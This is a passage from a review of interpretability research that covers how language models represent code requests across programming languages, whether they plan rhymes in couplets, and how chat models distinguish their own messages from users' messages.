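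A stricter experiment controlled for the shared wording. The edit was a modification, such as doubling the result or squaring each digit first, and the researchers estimated it only from prompts that differed from the target prompt in function, language and phrasing. For example, they might estimate "double the result" from Java prompts about the largest digit and apply it to a Haskell prompt about the product. Out of 160 attempts per model, this produced the right program 111 times in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen, 71 in the smaller Gemma and 48 in the larger one. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never did. Of RWKV-7's 49 incorrect programs, 48 visibly contained the modification but applied it wrongly.

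Those success rates are well below what a perfectly additive state would give. In Gemma-4-31B, a "square it" edit taken from the digit sum also worked for the product and the maximum, but only within a limited range of strengths. When the researchers moved the state gradually from one function to another, the model switched abruptly instead of writing a blend of the two, and the programs near the switching point were often invalid. The additive formula seems to be a good approximation over short distances but not across the whole space.

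### A summary, a copy or something in between

All of these prompts described the function in English, so the prompt state could be just a summary of the request, such as "digit product, Ruby". To test this, Christensen and colleagues replaced the description with a program. The model saw an example function in one programming language, followed by an instruction to write the function above. The researchers saved the state from the 39 positions of that instruction and put it into a prompt with no example. They named the language of the answer only after that, so the model couldn't have prepared a version in that language while it processed the example.

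One of the functions adds 1 to each digit before summing, which gives 5 + 1 + 8 = 14 for 407. When a state from a single example was transplanted, 93–100% of programs were correct, depending on the model. Without the transplant, none were. These figures exclude the many cases in which the model had already failed with the example masked. For this function in Qwen, only 27 of 90 language combinations remained, and 26 of those produced correct programs.

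Averaging the states from several languages unexpectedly removed the unusual extra step from the same function in Gemma-4-31B, leaving an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. The other three models kept the step in at least nine of the ten languages. The effect isn't general, but it shows how an average can make a representation look more abstract than any of the states that went into it.

If the state held a copy of the example, the model should reproduce the code exactly. The researchers checked this on 40 pairs per model in which the example and the answer were in the same language:

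| Model | Example visible: identical / correct | Example masked: identical / correct | State transplanted: identical / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 / 40 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 32 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 35 / 40 | 1 / 30 | 1 / 30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 / 40 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| RWKV-7 | 35 / 40 | – | 35 / 40 |

When the Gemma and Qwen models had access to the example, they nearly always copied it. Without it, they often still wrote a correct program, but almost never the same one. This resembles the earlier experiment in which Llama-3-8B, without its strongest token-copying heads, rewrote a short Python loop in another form. The models seem to preserve what a program computes better than its exact wording.

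"Identical" is a strict standard, though, since one renamed variable would presumably fail it. RWKV-7, unlike the other models, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases from the transplanted state alone, so a recurrent network's state can evidently hold something close to the full text. The other models' state may therefore be more abstract partly because they carry little into those 39 positions when they can normally attend to earlier text.

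The state also reflects the conventions of the example's programming language. In one case, the researchers had Gemma write Java and added a state for "use iteration" taken from Haskell. When asked in words to use iteration, Gemma writes an ordinary Java loop. With the Haskell state, it wrote valid Java that reduced a stream of digits to a single value, which is closer to how a Haskell programmer would do it. The strategy part of the state therefore isn't fully independent of the language, so strategy edits worked better when they came from the target language than when they were averaged over the other languages.

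### Why a model might gather the request

A toy model in the same paper helps explain why some models build a prompt state and others may not. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by one of three "functions" in one of eight "languages". The function sets the pattern of symbols. One function produces groups of three symbols in which the last is usually the sum of the first two modulo 3, so 2 and 2 are usually followed by 1. The language determines which tokens stand for the symbols, with 80% coming from a set shared by all the languages and 20% from the language's own set. Runs of blank tokens replaced the formatting instruction.

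Some of these transformers could attend to the whole sequence, and others only to the current token and the seven before it. Both kinds came within 0.001 nats of the best achievable loss on next-token prediction. In the composition test, the models with the short window succeeded in 99% of trials and those with full attention in 9%. The full-attention models passed only 8% of the time even when they had received the correct prompt from the start and the researchers then masked it, so editing wasn't their main problem.

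A model with full attention can always go back to the description, so nothing in its training rewards copying the information into the blanks. With a short window, the model has to relay the information or lose it. The comparison is imperfect because the short-window models also had eight layers instead of four, but it fits the pattern among the large models, where those with local or linear attention did best without the description. It also means that good predictions alone are little evidence of whether a model has a prompt state. Christensen and colleagues note that the toy experiment doesn't prove that large models acquire their prompt states for the same reason.

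### Whether one programming language sits in the middle

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of a single made-up function, such as counting the distinct digits in a number. The capable models could then write each function in more than one language other than Python. Pythia learned the function in Python but couldn't transfer it. The capable models' transfer is consistent with a shared representation, but a model that handles other languages by way of Python would show it too.

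In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pivot in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models translate short pieces of code between seven languages, in 42 directions, and used the logit lens to see which tokens appeared in the intermediate layers. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, for instance, "interval", "range" and "until" appeared in the middle layers. These words describe what Rust's two-dot range symbol means, though none of them is a keyword in Java or Rust.

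Across all the translations, hardly anything was readable in the first half of the layers. After that, English words had the highest probabilities, followed by the keywords of all the programming languages combined. Among individual programming languages, the output language ranked first, followed by C++ and C#. The input language had less influence. The word lists may explain part of this ranking, because an English dictionary is far larger than any set of keywords, C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword sets, and words such as "if", "for" and "return" belong to both English and many programming languages.

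Kargaran and colleagues also searched for neurons that specialise in one language. For each neuron they measured how often it was active on text in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed the entropy

$$-\sum_z p_z\log p_z,$$

which is low when most of the activity belongs to one language. With three languages, shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.95, not far below the maximum of 1.10. They then switched off the neurons with low entropy and checked whether the model became worse at predicting text in that language only.

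In Llama 3.1 this worked for most languages but poorly for C# and Java, the two whose code was most similar to code in other languages. In CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code, only English had neurons that clearly mattered more for it than for the other languages. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce syntax. These results are consistent with models that share much of their processing across languages and do some language-specific writing at the end. However, the results depend on the thresholds for counting a neuron as specific, and both models come from the Llama family.

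*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, September 2026) questions whether comparisons of this kind can identify a central language at all, and points to two distortions. First, as with sentences, unrelated programs look alike because their vectors share a common direction. In CodeLlama, random pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer. Second, code length affects the results. Solutions to the same set of programming problems averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and in Qwen2.5-Coder the correlation between a language's average code length and its apparent closeness to English was up to 0.96 at some layers.

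Diera and colleagues subtracted the average vector and compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters. With these corrections, no programming language was consistently central in the three models they tested. Python and Ruby were close in all three, while C and C++ formed a strong pair in only two. Kargaran and colleagues' finding that C# aligns best with other languages may therefore be partly due to program length. Their measure is probably less sensitive to the common direction, since it is based on whether a program is more similar to its own translation than to any other program.

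Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were consistently closest to the English problem descriptions, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Vocabulary overlap doesn't explain this, because Java shared the most words with the descriptions.

Diera and colleagues also tested how well each language could serve as a meeting point for two others. They learned a rotation from each language's vectors into those of a candidate pivot, using one set of problems. On 100 new problems, they mapped a Java solution and all the Rust solutions, say, into the pivot's space and checked how high the matching Rust solution ranked. Repeating this for every pair gave each of the 11 candidates an average position, where 1 would be the best:

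| Task | Best pivots | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match code with code | PHP 4.4, C++ 4.4, JavaScript 4.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Match English with code | Ruby 2.4, Python 3.2, JavaScript 4.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Between programming languages, several pivots did about equally well, and Python was second to last. Between English and code, Ruby and Python did clearly better than the other pivots. This could explain why Python seems so prominent in models' behaviour without being central to their code representations, since people mostly ask for code in English. But the researchers imposed the pivot, and they say the test doesn't show that a model goes through Ruby or Python when it writes code. The three models were also small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

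Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide some behavioural evidence on how an English pivot would affect code translation. In *NL in the Middle*, they had an open model called Open GPT4 8X7B translate programs between five programming languages. Direct translation produced working code 28.6% of the time. The rate fell to 10.7% when the model summarised the program in English and wrote the new version from the summary alone. With the same worked example in the prompt for both methods, direct translation succeeded 33.5% of the time, while writing the summary as a reasoning step, with the original program still in view, succeeded 42.4% of the time. CodeGen, an older model built for code, did much worse with the extra step.

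This suggests that ordinary English sentences leave out details a program needs, and that the model benefits from rereading the source even after it has described what the source does. An English-centred space is still possible, because an internal representation close to English could contain far more than a written summary.

### Content and form in ordinary text

Programs are easier to compare than prose because unit tests settle whether two of them do the same thing, but Christensen and colleagues cite two studies that point to a similar separation in ordinary language. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), by Feucht, Wallace and Bau, separates meaning from surface form in the vectors of individual words. *Differential Syntactic and Semantic Encoding in LLMs* (2026), by Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, does so for whole sentences.

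The separation also seems to depend on depth. When Christensen and colleagues had their models solve 20 programming tasks in all ten languages, differences between functions accounted for more of the variation in the middle layers than differences between languages did. Differences between languages accounted for more in the earlier and later layers, and in Pythia they did so in every layer. The equivalent for sentences would be that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" are closest together in the middle layers. Those two sentences aren't fully interchangeable, though, because the passive puts the cat first and changes the emphasis, whereas two programs can differ in every line and still pass the same tests.

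## Writing verse and planning ahead

Verse constrains word choice more than code does. The last word of a couplet must rhyme with the last word of the line above and make sense, and the words before it largely determine whether any rhyme can do both. "His hunger was like a starving" leads easily to "rabbit", while "His hunger kept him up until the" does not. A model could write the line for meaning and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick a rhyme early and write the line to fit it. Either method can produce a decent couplet, so the text alone rarely shows which one the model used.

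### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues examined a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same cross-layer transcoder they used for the opposites of "small". They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards, they found an important group of features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

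Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming sounds, which activate features for words that could end the next line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". These word features later help raise the probability of "rabbit". They seem to be ordinary word features with no special connection to planning. A "green" feature that played the same part in another poem responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled.

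To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The features also affected the words between the line break and the last word. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted others that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines that led up to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

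Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, the figure presumably counts the two words separately, for 35 successes out of 50. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads sensibly to the injected word. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

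"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model.

### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts, and the couplet contains both. The model represents "rabbit" at the line break (forward planning) and uses that representation to choose "like a starving" (backward planning). They call planning successful if the representation helps cause the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely.

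Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set similar conditions and explain why forward planning isn't enough. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model can predict the "is" in between without knowing the capital, so it hasn't worked backwards from the answer. A successful probe is even weaker evidence. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several numbers ahead, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

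### A test on 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for both parts of planning in 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 10 rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and 105 first lines for each. From these they built steering vectors, such as one from "-ing" to "-ight". They then multiplied each vector by 1.5 and added it at a single token near the end of a new first line.

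After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the models produced the original rhyme without steering.

A model that chose its rhyme only at the last word could also produce a new ending, so the researchers used a regeneration test. They took a second line that the model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete what was left. Nothing in the remaining text, "Soaring above bathed in a golden", shows that it came from a couplet. These words should still lead to "light" or something that rhymes with it if the model had prepared for the rhyme, but they shouldn't favour that rhyme if the model had chosen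 it only at the last word.

Some rhymes will occur by chance, so the researchers compared the result with how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. Suppose that 30% of lines written to rhyme with "night" get back a word that rhymes with it, while words from each of the other families appear in 2% on average. The 28-percentage-point difference would be evidence that the words in the line had set up the rhyme. All 23 models scored above chance.

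The poem's subject could produce some of this effect without planning. A first line ending in "wing" is often about a bird, and a second line about a bird may well end in "sing", whatever it has to rhyme with. The steered lines are a better test because the first line stays the same and only the rhyme changes. They led back to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one. But the test doesn't show how early the preparation began, since choosing "golden" just before "light" would be enough to pass. In at least one example from Gemma3 27B, steering had already changed the most likely second word of the line.

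### How the rhyme reaches the middle of a line

Maar and colleagues traced the mechanism in four couplets by the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, at points where steering strongly affected what came next. One first line ends in "reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick", but with steering towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain". The researchers ran the model without steering and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads with their outputs from the steered run. The share of the steering effect that this recovered is

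$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}},$$

where $d$ is the score of the first token of the steered phrase minus that of the unsteered one. In this couplet, $d$ was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so the heads recovered 7.21/8.08, or 89%, of the effect. Across the four couplets, they recovered 59% to 93%. In one where they recovered 66%, the model still preferred its original wording, so recovering most of the effect doesn't always change the text.

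Both heads attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, but they contribute much to the next-word prediction only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line. Feed-forward layers then turn the rhyme information into predictions of particular words. Four couplets from one model are a small sample, and the researchers leave open whether other models also rely on a few heads.

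The choice between "a" and "an" in question answering is a simpler case of backward planning. The researchers paired nouns such as "heart" and "eye" and steered the models from one to the other at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering towards nouns that begin with a vowel, such as "eye", made "an" more common, and steering the other way made "a" more common.

The steering vector might have promoted the article without any plan for the noun. Another experiment tests this possibility with "is" and "are". The researchers asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remain if 4 of 7 are lost, and began its answer with "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" themselves, without steering, the model never wrote "1". So in this example, the vector seems to have changed the planned number as well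 as the verb. Across the whole test set, however, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

The heads that carried the rhyme information contributed little to question answering, where a different head was important. This is evidence against a single planning mechanism for both tasks.

### The last word or the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering worked at the line break, but most open models seem to store the rhyme at the last word of the first line. Steering at that word worked in every model Maar and colleagues tested, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

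Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same pattern with activation patching in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors at one position from one run to the other. In one success, the patched model completed a line about "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". When they replaced the vectors at every layer, the share of 100 completions that took the new rhyme was:

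| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B appears to move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, replacing the vector at the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well after about layer 30. Replacing the vector at the line break then began to work, peaking at 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the effect, since patching only the rhyme information passing through them gave 57%. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

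In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, a probe could predict the rhyming word considerably better from the vector at the line break than from the vector at the next token. But changing the vector at the line break had much effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui suggest that in the other models, attention may collect information about the rhyme at the line break without later layers using it. This may help explain why Nanda's group couldn't replicate the Jacobian-lens results for poetry in Qwen 3.6 27B, although that model is newer than the ones in this study.

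Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but it failed when they blocked attention to both. So Gemma, too, doesn't rely on the line break alone. The position sweep in Claude 3.5 Haiku might have missed a similar division between the two positions, because it changed features for whole words such as "rabbit" and not for the sound of "it".

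### Larger models and more planning

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size in the Qwen3 family. They began with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size and exceeded 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

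The smaller models often represented the upcoming word but didn't use it to choose the word before it. On a similar task with "is" and "are", they could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". Turning off the features for words such as "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an". When the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models failed, multiplying those features by five often corrected the article. They seem to have much of the necessary mechanism, but it is too weak.

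Couplets produced less evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as rhymes. Its circuit for this task does little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching line ending cause attention heads to retrieve the sound of the first line's last word.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those for another. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but these changes didn't clearly make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and original lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme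 again, it produced that rhyme about equally often after either version.

This seems to conflict with the regeneration results, which included Qwen3 models, but the difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering towards the rhyme when the model generated the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only the earlier words of the second line could favour the rhyme. Their test is therefore better at detecting weak preparation, and a score above chance doesn't mean the model prepared much.

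Some of the larger models' circuits contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated these features in simple stories, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word. This looks like planning a few words ahead, but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after easier ways of improving their predictions run out. Ordinary pretraining may also reward planning less than one would expect. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from the correct article. A model trained on its own outputs has to continue from the word it chose, even if that word was wrong. This is consistent with what Maar and colleagues found, that instruction-tuned models generally score higher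 on planning than base models, although neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Early commitment and null results in small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) looked in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for the mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model's early layers determine its answer, attention heads carry that answer to the output, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to layers rather than position in the text, so a model could show prolepsis without choosing a rhyme before the line begins.

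The main experiment used four-line poems with the last word missing. In one, the third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with it and injected one for "around". The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only when Jacopin intervened at the final token of the prompt, just before the missing word, when the model had no line left to plan. In the April version of the paper, Jacopin treated this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. Jacopin corrected the claim in a note in the July version, reporting that the line break had no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

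Jacopin also proposed that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. The evidence is weak. One comparison is between a single 16-layer model and a single 26-layer model that also differs in its training data and design. In another test, Gemma produced no rhymes in 10 couplets when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, but the intact model had rhymed in only two. A model that rhymes 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of producing no rhymes in 10 attempts. Jacopin calls the depth threshold a hypothesis in the July version.

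The same pattern appeared when Llama recalled facts, though mostly through different attention heads. Replacing the vectors for a question's subject in the first four layers changed 22.5% of answers, while replacing them in the last four changed none of 596. Jacopin can't rule out that transformers generally behave this way.

In September, Jacopin (2026) published a fairer test in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The prompts stopped at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break while suppressing the original rhyme made 703 of 720 lines begin with "around", compared with none without it. But the intervention had no clear effect on the rhyme at the end of the line, about six words later. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

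With the intervention, the number of lines that ended in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. This increase is hard to read as evidence of planning, because many of the lines already began with "around" and some simply repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the word, the count was 17 without the intervention and zero with it.

The features might have been a poor choice, because Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a finished line. A further experiment avoided this problem by copying the whole vector at the line break, at every layer, from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the last word of its third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The two poems' vectors differed,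 so the line break held some information about the preceding word, but the test did not detect the model using it for the rhyme. To be detectable, the new rhyme would have had to appear in about 1.4% of lines.

This is convincing for Gemma 2 2B, the only model in the patching experiment. It also agrees with the larger comparisons, where the line break mattered in only a few models. But it doesn't show that small models choose their rhymes at the last moment, because the patch left the last word of the third line in place, and later positions could still attend to it. Jacopin therefore describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

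### A stored rhyme or a plan

Nearly all of these results are consistent with most of the models not planning. To rhyme, a model needs information about how the first line ended, and attention makes that information available at later positions. Steering at the first line's last word is therefore much like changing that word in the prompt. Replacing "wing" with "night" would probably make the next line end in "-ight", but that wouldn't show that the model had planned the ending.

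This account of where the rhyme is stored and how it reaches the end of the next line seems fair for most open models, and the Qwen circuit works in much the same way. Steering also controls sounds better than it controls words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the choice between "light" and "night", they changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. At the end of the first line, these models probably represent something closer to "rhymes with night" than to a particular final word.

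The results of the regeneration test are harder to explain if the model uses the rhyme only to choose the last word, because then the preceding words wouldn't prepare for it. A sceptic can reply that the model also uses the rhyme a few words earlier. The dispute is then largely about what counts as "planning". Maar and colleagues' definition of backward planning includes choosing "golden" because something like "light" has to follow, even if the model used the rhyme only one word ahead. Someone who thinks planning requires choosing the final word before the line starts would disagree.

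Claude 3.5 Haiku is the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. "Rabbit" and "habit" don't appear in the prompt, so the model had to do more than store the sound of "grab it". It had to work out candidate endings and represent them at the line break, where they influenced the wording of the whole line. However, this result has the least independent support. Gemma-3-27B comes closest among the open models, since it moves information about the rhyme to the line break and uses it there, but there is much less evidence that it selects a specific word.

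### Longer plans and verse from prose

The evidence for plans longer than a line is weaker. Dong and colleagues probed prompts for information about the stories that models were about to write, and Pochinkov decoded the topic of a paragraph just before it began. Hanna and Ameisen object that both studies show only that the information is present. A model asked for a story about a shipwreck will represent ships before it starts writing, whether or not it has planned any of the plot.

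Ordinary text doesn't seem to require much planning of particular words. Probes that Ma and Rui trained on general text predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better. Carrying information that far ahead helps the model rhyme. A model could still plan the topic or argument of a longer text without representing any particular future word, and a probe for single tokens would probably miss that kind of planning.

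None of these studies has a model turn a given prose text into verse. They supply a first line and leave the content of the second open, which makes rhyming easier. After the line about the brick house, "every trick" and "sun and rain" are both acceptable, even though they mean different things. To turn a prose account of a storm into couplets, a model would have to find rhymes without losing the facts, and it might have to reorder those facts so that a word it can rhyme falls at the end of a line.

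Researchers could adapt the same interventions to that task by changing the rhyme at the end of one line and checking whether the next line reports the same event in different words. If it did, the model could vary the rhyme while keeping the content, much as Christensen and colleagues changed a program's language while keeping its function. If the event changed as well, the model would be fitting the content to the rhyme. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

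## How chat models represent the conversation and their own reply

People usually ask for code or verse in the middle of a conversation, often as a follow-up to something the model has already written. For example, a user might ask for a function that adds the digits of a number, get one in Python, and then write "now in JavaScript". The source text for this second conversion is the model's earlier answer, so the model needs a way to distinguish its own text from the user's.

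### One sequence with role markers

A chat template is the set of fixed tokens that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common one derived from ChatML, an early OpenAI format. Each message consists of an opening marker, the name of a role, the text and a closing marker, in that order. The usual roles are "system" for background instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model.

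In the digit example, the model receives a single sequence. It starts with an opening marker, the word "user", the first request and a closing marker. The next message has the same format, with the word "assistant" and the Python function between the markers. "Now in JavaScript" follows as another user message. The software then adds an opening marker and the word "assistant", with no text after them. Prefill ends there. Decoding starts with the first token of the JavaScript answer and continues until the model produces a closing marker.

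The model generated the Python function in the first turn, but in the second turn the function is part of the prompt and passes through the same layers and weights as the user's words. If a user had pasted in the same function, only the role name and any other formatting the template adds would differ. Each token in a message can attend to the role name in front of it, so the role can affect the vectors throughout the message.

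In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. In instruction tuning, as Lambert explains, developers leave the user's messages out of the training loss, so the model learns to write answers but not to predict questions. The late layers at a user token are therefore less needed to predict the user's next word, and post-training could use them for something else.

### What changes when only the role changes

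Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how 25 open-weight chat models represent roles. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions that avoid "I" and "you", and placed each one in a conversation as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. For each layer, they compared the three versions with the ratio

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2},$$

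where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the vectors for the user and system versions, and the other two distances involve the assistant version. If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. The equivalent ratio for the user version is 8/5, or 1.6, so the assistant version is the one that stands apart.

In 13 of the 25 models, the assistant version stood apart in at least 80% of the test texts at some layer beyond the first third. In Qwen3.8-27B, it did so at all 64 layers. In this model, the input embeddings of the three role names are about equally far apart ($R_A$ = 0.98), but the ratio for the message text is already 0.26 after the first layer. The difference between the assistant version and the other two is as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions falls by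 half. The other 12 models may still represent all three roles, but they don't separate the assistant from the other two in this way.

Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message. For assistant messages, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77, compared with at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models could pick out assistant messages, and all seven were among the 13 whose vectors set those messages apart. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of this would be

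$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}\approx 0.004.$$

Several of the 25 models come from the same developers, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it would be from 25 independent models.

The interventions provide more convincing evidence. At each layer, the researchers found the eight directions that best separated the assistant version from the user version, then replaced the assistant version's coordinates along those directions with the user version's. In all seven configurations, covering six models, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made every configuration more likely to answer "you" for a user message, but the effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the original gap. Neither edit stopped the models from reporting the last number in the message or multiplying two numbers.

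A number-guessing game tested whether the same directions matter when the model isn't asked who wrote a message. One message said that its writer had chosen a secret number, so the model had to let the user guess if the message was its own, and guess the number itself if the message was the user's. Some models couldn't play even without edits. In those that could, whenever the edits changed the model's role, they changed it as predicted.

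These experiments also show that in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, later computation reads the role information mainly at the template tokens that close the message. These tokens have no meaning of their own, but they come after the whole message, so they are a convenient place to gather information about it. Christensen and colleagues found something similar when they edited a request through the formatting instruction that followed it.

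However, the messages differ in more than the role name, because Qwen3.8's template also puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the assistant version stood apart at only 9 of the 64 layers. More of the effect remained when the model reasoned before it answered. Qwen3.8 evidently relies heavily on this block to identify its own messages. Such formatting can't explain every result, because two other models set assistant messages apart without any additions of this kind.

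### Correcting an error under another label

A role can also affect what a model does with a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning. They kept only the problems on which the model did not correct the error in the next two turns, then told the model to audit its reasoning.

In the baseline, the statement appeared only in the reasoning. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, a tool result or a memory block in a system message. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the statement as wrong. The study covered nine models and three kinds of problem, in 12 combinations with 30 problems each. These are some of the correction rates:

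| Model and problem type | Own reasoning only | Copy in a user message | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 93% |

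In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one kind of copy raised the rate significantly, and the best copy raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase for gpt-oss-20B wasn't significant, partly because that model already corrected most of the errors.

Drawing attention to the claim by repeating it seems to explain only a small part of the memory block's effect. When Chen and colleagues put the second copy in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning instead, the rate rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. The role also explains only part of the effect. Plain brackets around the copy raised the rate from 17% to 33%, and a tag with no role raised it to 40%, so nearly half of the memory block's effect may come from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The tag's name mattered too, since a nonsense tag in a system message worked less well than "memory".

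The copies did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the role mainly affected whether they mentioned it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something they can reject. This explanation fits the behaviour, but a probe on the final layer couldn't predict which errors a model would correct, so the internal mechanism is unknown. The researchers also selected problems that the models had already failed, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

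Phi-4 is useful for comparing the two studies. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, its vectors set assistant messages apart, but it couldn't reliably identify those messages when asked. It still had some of the largest gains from relabelling. A model's response can apparently depend on a message's role even when the model can't reliably identify that role.

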